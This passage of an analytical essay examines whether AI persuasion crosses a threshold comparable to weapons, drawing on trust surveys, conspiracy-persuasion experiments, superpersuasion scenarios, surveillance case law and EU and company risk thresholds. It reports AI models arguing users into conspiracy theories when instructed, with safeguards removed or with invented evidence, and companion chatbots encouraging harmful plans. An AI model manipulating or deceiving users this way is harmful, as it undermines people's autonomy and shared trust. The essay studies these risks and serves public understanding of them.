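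A few sources have also dominated before, as when three networks supplied most American television news for decades. Anyone could check those broadcasts for bias, but Johnson's conversation with the chatbot is private. Researchers can put their own questions to the chatbot, but it may answer them differently than it answered him.

### An arms race that destroys trust

The mutual destruction that the Consilience Project fears could happen even if no campaign succeeded. As rivals match one another's deceptions, people learn that any document, witness or video may be fake, and begin to doubt real ones. Eventually they cannot agree on enough facts to govern themselves. The Consilience Project thinks leaders suffer as well, because they depend on officials who deceive for a living and on experts who grew up with the propaganda. During the Cold War, both the CIA and the KGB misled their own governments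 about how well their campaigns were working.

As persuasion becomes cheaper, more people can produce convincing false testimony. It used to be reasonable to believe most of what one saw and heard because such testimony was expensive to produce.

The first step of the argument is sound. Suppose a deceptive campaign brings a party a benefit of 3, but each of two rival parties loses 2 from reduced public trust. The table shows what one party gains or loses.

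| | Rival is honest | Rival deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Party is honest | 0 | −2 |
| Party deceives | +1 | −1 |

Whatever the rival does, the party is better off by 1 if it deceives. If both reason this way, each ends up at −1 when both could have had 0, so an agreement to stop would help them both.

It doesn't follow that trust will collapse completely, because deception pays less as fewer people believe it. Suppose that a forged video is worth $10 to its maker if everyone would believe it, and proportionally less if fewer would. Forgers stop when the video costs as much as it earns:

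share of people who still believe = cost of a forgery ÷ $10

Suppose a forger gains $10 each time someone believes a forgery. If a forgery costs $5 to make, forging stops being worthwhile when trust falls below 50 per cent, so trust settles there. If it costs 50 cents, trust can fall to 5 per cent before forging stops being worthwhile. Falling trust therefore limits forgery, but cheaper forgery lets trust fall further, even if the forgeries are no more convincing.

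This calculation assumes that people treat all sources alike, but they can keep believing their friends and a newspaper they know while ignoring strangers online. In SciTechDaily's *The AI Threat You’ll Never See Coming Is Already Talking to You* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of Schroeder's co-authors, predicts that people will trust unknown voices on social media less, which would help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to spread. That would be a loss for democracy, but a much smaller one than if people could no longer rely on anyone's testimony.

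The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker still. A government that fires nuclear missiles can expect to lose its own cities within hours. Loss of trust is slow and hard to trace, and much of it harms bystanders, so fear of it will probably deter nobody. Some governments may even want it, if they aim to confuse a rival's citizens. The problem looks more like overfishing, where each boat takes a little too much but no single catch depletes the stock. The Consilience Project also cites the collapse of the Soviet Union, but Stalin died in power in 1953 and the state he had built lasted another 38 years, so a society can evidently survive a great deal of organised lying.

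There are some signs of a race. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, discusses using AI agents in offensive information operations. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, told another Lawfare podcast that fear of influence operations feeds on itself, because the belief that they are a huge threat attracts more people into the business. The Consilience Project concedes that exposing propaganda also makes people more suspicious of everything. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2024) found in an experiment that Americans who read alarming warnings about disinformation became less satisfied with their democracy.

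Most of the rise in distrust came too early for AI to be the cause. In 1976, 72 per cent of Americans told Gallup they had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media. The figure was 32 per cent in 2016 and 28 per cent in 2025, so 40 points of the 44-point fall came before anyone could use a modern chatbot. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018, and was still 34 per cent in a Pew Research Center survey in 2023 and 2024. Across nearly 50 countries, the Reuters Institute found that trust in news stayed at 40 per cent from 2023 to 2025, the years in which chatbots became popular. Young Americans have become less wary of information from social media. In 2024 about half of adults under 30 told Pew they trusted it, almost as many as trusted national news organisations.

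These surveys cover institutions and people in general, so they might miss a growing reluctance to believe genuine evidence. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested for that more directly in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it. Participants still believed video, at least in the years before AI video became good and cheap.

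### Harm to a person and harm to the public

Some of these harms have an identifiable victim. The woman who overpays for flowers has a complaint against the florist, even if nobody else in the city has ever been treated that way. The law can help her in familiar ways. Calo gives the example of American estate agents who represent buyers but earn more when the buyer pays more. Some jurisdictions therefore impose a duty of fair dealing on these agents.

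Harm to collective knowledge may have no individual victim. When many voters follow the same good adviser, each has chosen freely and learned something. A reader who sees one post from a crowd of fake accounts is barely harmed, and may even have read a true statement. The damage is to the public's ability to find out what it thinks, correct its mistakes and hold anyone responsible, so a rule that relies on individual complaints will probably miss it.

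| Mechanism | Main harm | Would it remain if no message became more persuasive? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal approach at mass-market cost | Autonomy, and self-government when the target is a vote | Partly |
| Fake crowds | Collective knowledge, and the safety of people they harass | Yes |
| Propaganda with few workers | Public accountability | Yes |
| Reliance on a few advisers | Collective decisions | Yes |
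| Escalating deception | Shared trust | Yes, but probably short of collapse |

Whether personalised messages cause a new kind of harm depends on how persuasive the software is. If it persuades people no better than a billboard does, personalising its messages achieves nothing. But if it is even as persuasive as an ordinary salesman, millions of people will get an individual pitch that no salesman would have had time to give them. The other four mechanisms depend on how many speakers there seem to be, how few people it takes to run them, how many listeners share a source and how cheaply anyone can forge evidence. An experiment that measures how much one conversation changes one person's views would detect none of these four.

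## Does the comparison with weapons survive people's ability to resist and reply?

Unlike a bomb, which destroys a house whatever the people inside think, a message has no effect until someone believes it or acts on it. People can also ignore the message, check it or listen to the other side. Defenders of the continuity view see this as the main reason to doubt that words could ever be weapons of mass destruction. Some features of nuclear weapons still apply to persuasion, though mostly in special cases.

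### The nuclear features, tested one by one

| What made nuclear weapons different | Does it apply to persuasion by AI? |
|---|---|
| Harm too fast for repair or second thoughts | Only when people must decide within hours or days |
| A defence that stops most of the attack still fails | Only where one success is enough, as in some frauds |
| Harm without first defeating the enemy's forces | Yes, but broadcasting already allowed it |
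| A few people decide | Yes for the senders, no for the targets |

AI can write a message in under a second, but the opinions it changes mostly return to what they were within months, which leaves time to undo the harm. Speed matters more when people are about to make a decision. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, phone calls used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that up to 20,000 voters received the calls. The state's attorney general announced the next day that the voice seemed to be artificial, and Biden won easily.

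A bank run leaves less time to reply. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, many of whom had read one another's warnings online, tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The bank really was in trouble and AI was not involved, but a convincing false alarm might cause a run in the same way. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) worried about something similar in politics. They argued that new ideas have usually spread from person to person, but software that talks directly to millions of people could change mass opinion before institutions have time to react. Nobody has yet documented such a shift.

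Brodie's point about defence was that a country could shoot down nine bombers in ten and still lose its cities. Most propaganda is not like that. If a campaign would have won over 1,000 voters and a platform removes nine tenths of its messages, it wins over roughly 100. Fraud is closer to the nuclear case. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which his colleagues were forgeries. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts on a company, each with one chance in 1,000 of working:

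chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

A filter that stops 90 per cent of the attempts lowers the chance of a successful fraud to about 10 per cent. If AI then lets the criminals try ten times as often for the same money, the chance goes back to 63 per cent. The company has reason to worry, but losing money to a fraud is far less serious than losing a city to a single bomb that gets through.

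The third feature carries over best. The Consilience Project points out that armies traditionally used propaganda to prepare the way for soldiers, as the United States did when it entered the Second World War. During the Cold War, propaganda became a way of fighting in itself, and a government can now try to influence the citizens of a country whose army it has never fought. But Germany was already broadcasting to British homes in English in 1939. The Consilience Project went further and claimed that bombs and guns now mainly support information campaigns, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine a few months later fit that claim poorly.

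AI also lets a few people run a campaign that once needed hundreds, leaving fewer propagandists who might refuse to continue. But the audience can still refuse, whereas a missile needs no cooperation from the people it hits. RTLM had a small staff, but the worst harm it caused depended on tens of thousands of Rwandans each taking up a weapon.

### Vigilant listeners

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most theories of propaganda assume. If listeners had usually lost out by believing others, evolution would have made them stop listening. People check whether a claim fits what they already know, and whether the speaker is competent and means well. Absurd stories spread, but few people act on them. When a rumor spread that Democratic politicians were holding children captive in a Washington pizzeria, one man went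 there with a rifle, but most of those who believed it did nothing or at most left the restaurant a bad review.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, apply this argument to AI and elections. They cite a meta-analysis covering 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and err more often by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Repetition seems to persuade less than one might expect. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. Repeatedly hearing Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

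Before the 2024 elections, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, called AI forgeries of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote. Simon and Altay conclude that traditional influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered far more. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results, according to Tech Policy Press. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) replied that nobody should mistake this calm for stability. They have a point, because the fears of 2024 were mostly about forged images and recordings, while the large effects researchers have measured since then come from conversations.

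Some newer evidence is harder to reconcile with vigilance. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI system, which argued either for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o changed belief by about as much in each direction. Participants also thought the misleading AI gave stronger arguments and more new information, and they trusted AI more afterward.

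Costello and colleagues' explanation is that people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation. According to Mercier, listeners judge a claim partly by how well someone argues for it. An AI can supply a dozen relevant-sounding facts on any subject. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, add that readers take fluent, detailed writing as a sign of expertise. That used to be fairly sensible, because writing well about a subject generally required knowing something about it. But all the participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so the experiments don't show that AI could convince a firm sceptic that the moon landings were fake.

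People also can't guard against influence they don't notice. Burtell and Woodside imagine a man who asks his AI companion what to have for dinner, and it names a restaurant that has paid to be mentioned. After a political debate, the same companion might ask what he thought of it and gently cast doubt on one candidate. He has no reason to be wary, because he thinks he is chatting. The Consilience Project similarly says that the best propaganda does not look like propaganda.

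Averages may also hide people who resist much less than others. When Costello and colleagues pooled their experiments, arguing for a theory rather than against it made a difference of 39 points in the most movable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least movable. People who trusted AI moved more, and frequent users moved less. A twofold difference is substantial, but it does not suggest that a large group of people is helpless.

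The worst cases are much rarer. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay discussed below, mentions several suicides linked to chatbots and a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a Replika companion. He seems to have had the idea before he started using the chatbot, which encouraged him. By 2020 Xiaoice, a companion chatbot popular in China, had had 660 million users, according to Burtell and Woodside. If a product with that many users gravely harmed one in a million, it would harm 660 people. That would be a strong case for safety rules, but any deaths would resemble those from a dangerous drug more than those from a bomb.

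### Rivals who answer

Arguments can cancel each other out but, as Schelling observed, two cities that burn each other down do not. Costello and colleagues tested whether arguments can be undone at the end of their experiments, by telling misled participants about the deception and having the AI correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

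But these were ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes and reached everyone who had heard the false claims, and whoever made it knew exactly what those claims were. A newspaper that wants to correct what a chatbot said in a private conversation doesn't know what was said or who heard it. The person may also have voted or sent money before any correction arrives.

Cancelling out also requires that rivals reach about the same number of people. Suppose that a conversation wins over 5 in every 100 people for whichever party runs it. If two parties each talk to 30 per cent of voters, neither gains. If one talks to 60 per cent and the other to 20 per cent:

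net gain = (0.60 − 0.20) × 5 per cent = 2 per cent of all voters

Burtell and Woodside expect AI to favour whoever has the most money, personal data and AI expertise, and whoever faces the fewest legal restrictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020). The balance between ideologies might not change if they all had equally good tools, but he thought the tools would be unevenly distributed and that large movements would have more data to improve theirs. He thought the likely result was a world with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

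Kokotajlo compared persuasion and its defences with weapons and armour, where the advantage has shifted back and forth over the centuries. He suspected that persuaders would now gain the advantage, because the public used to have time to learn to recognise each new kind of propaganda, whereas software can learn from millions of conversations at once. Ribbonfarm's *The Digital Maginot Line* (2018) similarly complained that governments tend to prepare for the tactics of the last campaign against them. The title refers to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

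AI weakens the common argument that lying takes less effort than refuting a lie, because the model that wrote the lie can write the refutation for the same few cents. The defender still has to find out who has heard the lie and get those people to listen. Attackers have an easier job, since they can choose whom to approach and may need only a few successes.

### Scarce attention

A message has to get people's attention before it can manipulate them, whereas a nuclear weapon harms its victims whether or not they notice it. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements during the 2024 presidential election, yet Simon and Altay think most messages still have difficulty reaching their intended audience. Voters have too much else to read and watch, and those who follow politics closely have usually made up their minds. AI increases the number of messages but not the time people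 have for them.

This is a good objection to the idea that a flood of AI-written posts will overwhelm the public, but it is weaker when people start the conversation themselves. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now get election information from chatbots. A campaign has to send dozens of texts to get one conversation, but the company that runs a popular chatbot already has the user's attention, as would anyone who could secretly influence its answers.

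Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, thought persuaders had always been limited by their inability to give each person this kind of attention. She accepted that advertising and canvassing hardly work, and her evolutionary explanation resembles Mercier's. Our ancestors had strong reasons to resist manipulation by strangers, so few easy tricks should be left. But people listen to their friends and partners. A persuader who could spend hours a day with each target might have as much influence as an opinionated and fairly charismatic spouse, without being any cleverer than one.

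Some evidence suggests that people will give AI this much time. In a study by the company behind Xiaoice, the chatbot's conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside also describe Replika users who quickly came to share intimate details of their lives, including one who called the chatbot a "wife kind of thing". Nobody has measured how far such a companion could change a user's politics over several years. Even the influence of real spouses is hard to estimate, as Barnes conceded, partly because people tend to marry someone they already agree with. A companion that suddenly took up a cause might also lose the trust that made it influential.

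### Persuasion that spreads truths

The main defence against persuasion is more persuasion. Explosives have peaceful uses, such as mining, but setting them off inside a city doesn't protect it from bombs. Simon and Altay point out that when Elizabeth II died or Russia invaded Ukraine, almost everyone changed their beliefs within a day because they trusted the news. People also accept that continents move, though few could prove it. If persuasion stopped working, nobody could correct a false belief, so a society can't want its members to be immune to it.

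AI seems unusually good at such corrections. In 2024 the journal Science published experiments in which a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. Psychologists had mostly thought that facts couldn't change such beliefs because they were too closely tied to identity and distrust.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 American believers and varied one feature at a time to see which mattered.

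| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something else. A single tailored message was about four fifths as effective as a whole conversation. The comparisons were too small to rule out that telling people the AI's aim modestly reduced the effect, and the British experiment of July 2026 did find such a reduction. But if an AI can tell people its aim and still persuade them, it is not relying on deception.

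These results support both sides of the argument. Believers respond to evidence, much as Mercier would predict, which makes them easier to help. But somebody with false evidence can mislead people in the same way, as the experiments on uncertain participants show. Kokotajlo considered whether truth would prevail once every side had good tools for arguing. He thought it possible but unlikely, since two decades of the internet had not had that effect.

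Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did find some advantages for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. The share who said they would support the theory in an online post fell by about 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case in favour, and that rise could have been chance. The posts were mock ones, but people seem more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately suspect.

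AI developers can add to this advantage. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. Sometimes its search for true facts to defend a theory led it to argue against the theory instead. When it did argue for a theory, it still misled people by selecting and arranging true statements. A later experiment tested four leading models from early 2026 and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always promoted the theory when told to. GPT-5.2 did so only about a fifth of the time, and on average it reduced people's belief in the theory.

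Such safeguards protect only the users of models that have them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that training models to refuse harmful requests is a brittle defence, and they would put the main defences elsewhere. A model often can't detect what its output will be used for, since a request to write a persuasive message may come from a charity or a swindler. Someone who runs a downloaded model with its safeguards removed avoids refusals altogether.

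### Superpersuasion

So far the comparison has assumed a persuader somewhat better than a skilled person. If AI achieved superpersuasion, a hypothetical ability to persuade far beyond that of the most persuasive humans, people's ability to resist and reply would do little to protect them.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They think that chance plays a large part in whether someone gives in, and that humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. They also criticise researchers' tests, because participants lose nothing by agreeing with a statement, and even those who give a £20 bonus to charity are doing something people often do willingly.

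They made the same prediction about forecasting political events, and it has held up poorly. By 2026 AI forecasters had reached the level of the best humans, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes people who use them to beat betting markets. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that events are refuting the prediction about persuasion too. It cites the suicides, the plot against the Queen, and an experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued humans in debates when given personal information about them.

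The debates were about opinions, so they don't test the prediction. The deaths do involve self-interest of the most serious kind, but they don't show that the chatbots did more than a manipulative person could have, or that they gave anyone a wish he didn't already have. The closest thing to a fair test is the contest in which AI raised about three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but it involved at most £1. Ethics committees will not approve a test with high stakes, so this half of the prediction may stay unresolved until there is evidence from real crimes.

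It helps to separate several levels of ability that people might mean by superpersuasion or its beginnings.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Persuade like a good car salesman, or a friend who wants a favour | Much human persuasion rests on giving something in return |
| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a new cause | Such leaders owed much to their circumstances |
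| Charismatic leader for everyone | Do this to very many people at once, in the way that suits each | People may not differ enough for this to add much |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
| Arbitrary control | Make someone perform any action the body is capable of | The brain may be too complex to steer through conversation |

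AI has passed the first level in text conversations about politics, though it can't offer a test drive as a car salesperson can. The second is harder to judge because we mostly have records of the successes. Rasputin had great influence over the Russian royal family, but largely because the empress believed he could heal her son, and other nobles saw through him and murdered him. Dictators had a gift for speaking, but they also had posters on every street corner and a nation looking for a leader. An AI that could find the right words would not automatically have those advantages.

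The argument against the top two levels is that intelligence can't make up for limited communication. A chess program far stronger than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it starts with half its pieces, and a persuader that can only send text has to work with a few hundred words and whatever the other person chooses to reveal. The economist Bryan Caplan says "words don't work that way" and is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

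Caplan is very probably right about ten words. But the chess example doesn't reveal how large a handicap is large enough, and programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight. The channel also gets much wider over time. Someone who reads a companion's messages for an hour a day, at 240 words a minute, takes in more than five million words a year:

240 × 60 × 365 ≈ 5.3 million words

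The companion also learns a great deal from the replies. A limit on what one conversation can achieve is therefore weak evidence of what a relationship could achieve, although no one has ever gained complete control of another person through conversation, even over a lifetime.

Another reason to doubt the top level is that an attacker can't copy a person and test inputs on the copy. Researchers can make an AI system misbehave with strange inputs that look harmless to a person, and the human brain might have similar weaknesses. To find such an input for an AI, as Kokotajlo notes, an attacker can steal a copy of it and try inputs until one works.

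Barnes took the possibility of strong persuasion more seriously than Caplan does, but she had in mind something well short of mind control. She described three systems and estimated the chance that each would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

- *Highly competent persuasion*, to which she gave 15 per cent. People talk to an AI after a warning that it may lie and show them forged videos, and half of them still come away trusting it more than any other source.
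- *A companion bot*, 30 per cent. After some months, half of its users have an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would.
- *An assistant bot*, 30 per cent. It is so reliable on everyday matters that half of its users also trust it on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news.

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". Her assistant bot now looks the least speculative of the three, since some voters already ask a chatbot how to vote, though far fewer than half. She also calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations. A system could learn from these what persuades people, with more practice than any salesman gets. But she noted that people often say they agree without meaning it, so the system might learn little more than how to win polite agreement.

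Kokotajlo thought that persuasion would improve gradually, that defences would improve too, and that the public's ability to reason together would get somewhat worse. He did not expect AI to drive the world insane, and he gave only a 5 per cent chance that the problem would prove more important than making AI systems share human goals. But he argued that small gains can matter, and gave the example of software that makes an idea spread 10 per cent better. That would be enough to make a rumour close to the tipping point keep spreading instead of dying out.

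### Whether the threshold view needs the bomb

Present-day persuasion is more like poison gas than the atomic bomb, because masks made gas much less dangerous once soldiers expected it. Even this comparison understates people's defences, because a mask can't undo an injury the way a correction can undo a false belief. Superpersuasion would restore much of the nuclear analogy, but the case that it is possible is still mostly conjecture.

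Narayanan and Kapoor suggest nuclear power as a better comparison for AI in general, leaving military uses aside. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, because the country that runs an unsafe power station suffers most from an accident. This reasoning makes sense for accidents but fits manipulation poorly, because a government that deceives another country's voters mostly harms people abroad and so has much less reason to be careful.

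The threshold view does not need either comparison. Lin based his warning on the loss of logic, truth and a shared reality, which he regarded as the pillars of democratic government, and that argument does not require any message to resemble an explosion. Hinds and colleagues likewise see the main risk in the scale, speed and coordination of AI messages, even if each one is only modestly persuasive. Before the 2024 election, Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* described the same technology as a "threat amplifier" that was unlikely to bring "qualitatively new threats". The disagreement is about whether enough amplification would make the old defences fail, which can't be settled by the physics of nuclear weapons.

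Dropping the analogy changes which remedies look sensible. People respond to corrections, and at least one leading model mostly refused to mislead them, so defence deserves far more of the effort against manipulation than it could in a nuclear war. If there were no adequate defence, governments would have to rely on deterrence and treaties, as they do with nuclear weapons.

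## How can one judge whether a threshold has been crossed?

Police in the United States have always been free to follow a suspect along a public road. Electronic devices have gradually taken over most of that work, and courts have had to decide whether tracking a car with them is the same activity made more efficient or something new. No court has had to settle a similar series of cases about manipulation, so the tracking cases are a good place to learn what makes a threshold workable.

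### From the beeper to the phone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a judge's warrant to carry out a search. In United States v. Knotts (1983), officers had hidden a radio beeper in a container of chloroform to help them follow it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court ruled that this tracking was not a search. It applied the continuity view to policing, remarking that it had never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality. But it added that other principles might apply if technology made it possible to watch any citizen around the clock.

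In United States v. Jones (2012), the police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search. The majority opinion relied on the physical attachment of the device, but five justices thought that tracking someone for so long invaded privacy in itself. One of them, Samuel Alito, wrote that before computers, long surveillance was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". He concluded that 28 days was too long but did not set an exact limit.

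Judge Douglas Ginsburg had already written in a lower court's opinion on the case that "the difference is not one of degree but of kind," because a month of journeys reveals a way of life that a single journey doesn't. Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory. For example, a trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later, anyone with both records can guess that she is pregnant.

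McCubbin's *Summary* (2018) of the next big case, *Carpenter v. United States*, explains that police now needed a warrant to get a phone's location records from the phone company. That ruling covered seven days of records and left open whether shorter periods also required a warrant. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery in Virginia had obtained location data from Google for phones near the scene, including two hours of the eventual suspect's movements. The government argued that two hours was too little to count as a search. Five justices rejected this argument, and a sixth agreed with the result for other reasons. Alito dissented, partly because he thought the period was too brief.

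The majority pointed out that any grace period would raise awkward questions, such as whether an officer limited to six hours could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12.30 to 6.30 p.m. The Supreme Court was more troubled that the police could pick any hours they liked from a nearly complete record of a person's movements. So for phone locations, the threshold no longer depends on how much data the police take. A limit on manipulation that counted messages would have the same weakness, because a campaign allowed 1,000 a day could split into ten organisations and send 10,000.

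### A tenfold fall in cost

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, tried to replace Alito's vague line with a number. Following the law professor Harry Surden, they argued that when technology removes a cost that used to protect people, the law should replace the lost protection. They proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. They estimated the cost of following one suspect, pricing federal agents' time at $50 an hour.

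| Method | One day | 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $6,600 | $184,800 |
| One car and a beeper | $2,720 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $240 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $30–125 | $30–2,800 |

Over 28 days, tracking with five cars costs only 2.6 times as much as with a beeper, but the beeper costs 295 times as much as GPS. A tenfold threshold fits the Supreme Court's rulings, which allowed the beeper but not the GPS device. But Bankston and Soltani chose ten with these cases in mind, and 3 or 200 would have fitted just as well. They admitted that ten was somewhat arbitrary and did not want cost to be the only consideration.

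GPS devices let the FBI track more people than its agents could have followed. At the time of the Jones ruling, the bureau had about 3,000 devices in use. Secretly following 3,000 people without them would have taken 15,000 agents on duty at any moment. Since agents work about 50 hours a week, that would have required some 50,000 agents in total, and the bureau had 13,785. Judge Richard Posner had doubted in 2007 that mass tracking would be lawful merely because it was an efficient alternative to hiring another ten million police officers.

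The cost test also doesn't account for how many people a method affects. Police can use a device that imitates a phone mast to locate the phones around it. Two agents have to drive it around, so it costs as much per hour as a beeper and by this test needs no new rule. But it can pick up bystanders' phones as well as the suspect's.

### Kerr's objections

Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in the Fourth Amendment, accepts that the law should respond to technology. In *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012), he argued that courts tighten the rules when a new tool gives the government much more power and loosen them when its power shrinks. But about a year before Bankston and Soltani published their test, he objected to the mosaic theory because it counts a series of steps as a search even when no single step is one.

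One of Kerr's objections is that the judges who favoured the theory used different standards. Ginsburg compared what the police learned with what a stranger could have observed. Alito asked whether the investigation went beyond what society expects of the police, while Sonia Sotomayor asked whether the government could learn about people's private lives more or less at will. Kerr thought expectations were an especially poor standard, since few people have any idea how the police normally investigate crimes.

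He also asked which methods a court should add together, and how long the police must wait before the count starts again. If the 20th day of tracking turns all of it into a search, it is unclear whether a court should exclude all 20 days of evidence or only the last day's. And combining small pieces of information had always been considered good police work.

According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Kerr argued before the Jones decision that monitoring should need a warrant inside a protected space such as a home but not outside it, whatever the technology and however long the monitoring lasts. Any officer could apply this rule, but it would let the police record every journey anyone makes in public, which is the harm that worried the justices.

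Bankston and Soltani's test answers the objection about expectations, because anyone can check a price, but it does not answer the objections about adding things up. Courts have coped better than Kerr's list of difficulties might suggest. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020) reports a preliminary count of 139 opinions that applied the Carpenter ruling to a new question. Judges accepted in 71 of them that the amount of data mattered. No judge rejected the idea in the other 68, though many avoided it by treating Carpenter as a narrow ruling. Still, the decision in Chatrie suggests that Kerr had identified a real problem. The majority used line-drawing problems much like his as a reason to protect more data, whereas he had wanted to protect less and took the government's side in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026).

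### Thresholds written for manipulation

Lawmakers and AI companies have begun to write thresholds for manipulation too, mostly without numbers.

| Threshold | What crosses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique that distorts people's decisions and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | The practice is illegal |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | A model that creates an unacceptable risk of manipulating large populations or important decision-makers | The company must reduce the risk before going ahead |
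| OpenAI's "high" level, 2023–2025 | Persuasion close to that of people and events that sway a whole country | No release until safeguards lower the risk |
| Google DeepMind's critical level, 2025 | A model that could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | A safety review before release |

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. It covers techniques that change a person's decision by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed one. It lists subliminal techniques first, the kind Vicary claimed to have used in his bogus popcorn experiment nearly 70 years earlier.

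The Act's phrase "significant harm" applies more easily to a pensioner who is defrauded than to a voter who is misled. The preamble mentions harm to health and to financial interests, and accepts that harm may build up over time, but a vote for the wrong candidate is not an injury or a financial loss. The Act deals with elections mainly in a separate category of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but which their makers must test and document. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until as late as December 2027.

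The code of practice is voluntary and helps companies comply with the Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. Those rules took effect in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from August 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" and lists it as one of four risks that companies must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. However, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

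Akbulut and colleagues note that both European documents define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. This is hard to test before a model is released, because researchers can't ethically cause such harm. They can measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and treat this as a harm in itself because it disrespects a person's judgement. But Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of these techniques did not reliably predict whether people changed their minds. A company that counted only manipulative techniques could therefore hold back a harmless model or release a harmful one.

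OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 had four levels for persuasion. A model at the medium level was about as persuasive as ordinary human writing. At the high level, it was nearly as persuasive as "country-wide change agents", such as charismatic politicians and presidential debates. At the critical level, it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and several later models medium.

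The examples of the high level differ greatly in power, so reaching it is not always as alarming as it sounds. Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons (2023) studied 56 televised debates across seven decades of elections and found no effect on how voters made up their minds. A model could therefore match a presidential debate without persuading anyone.

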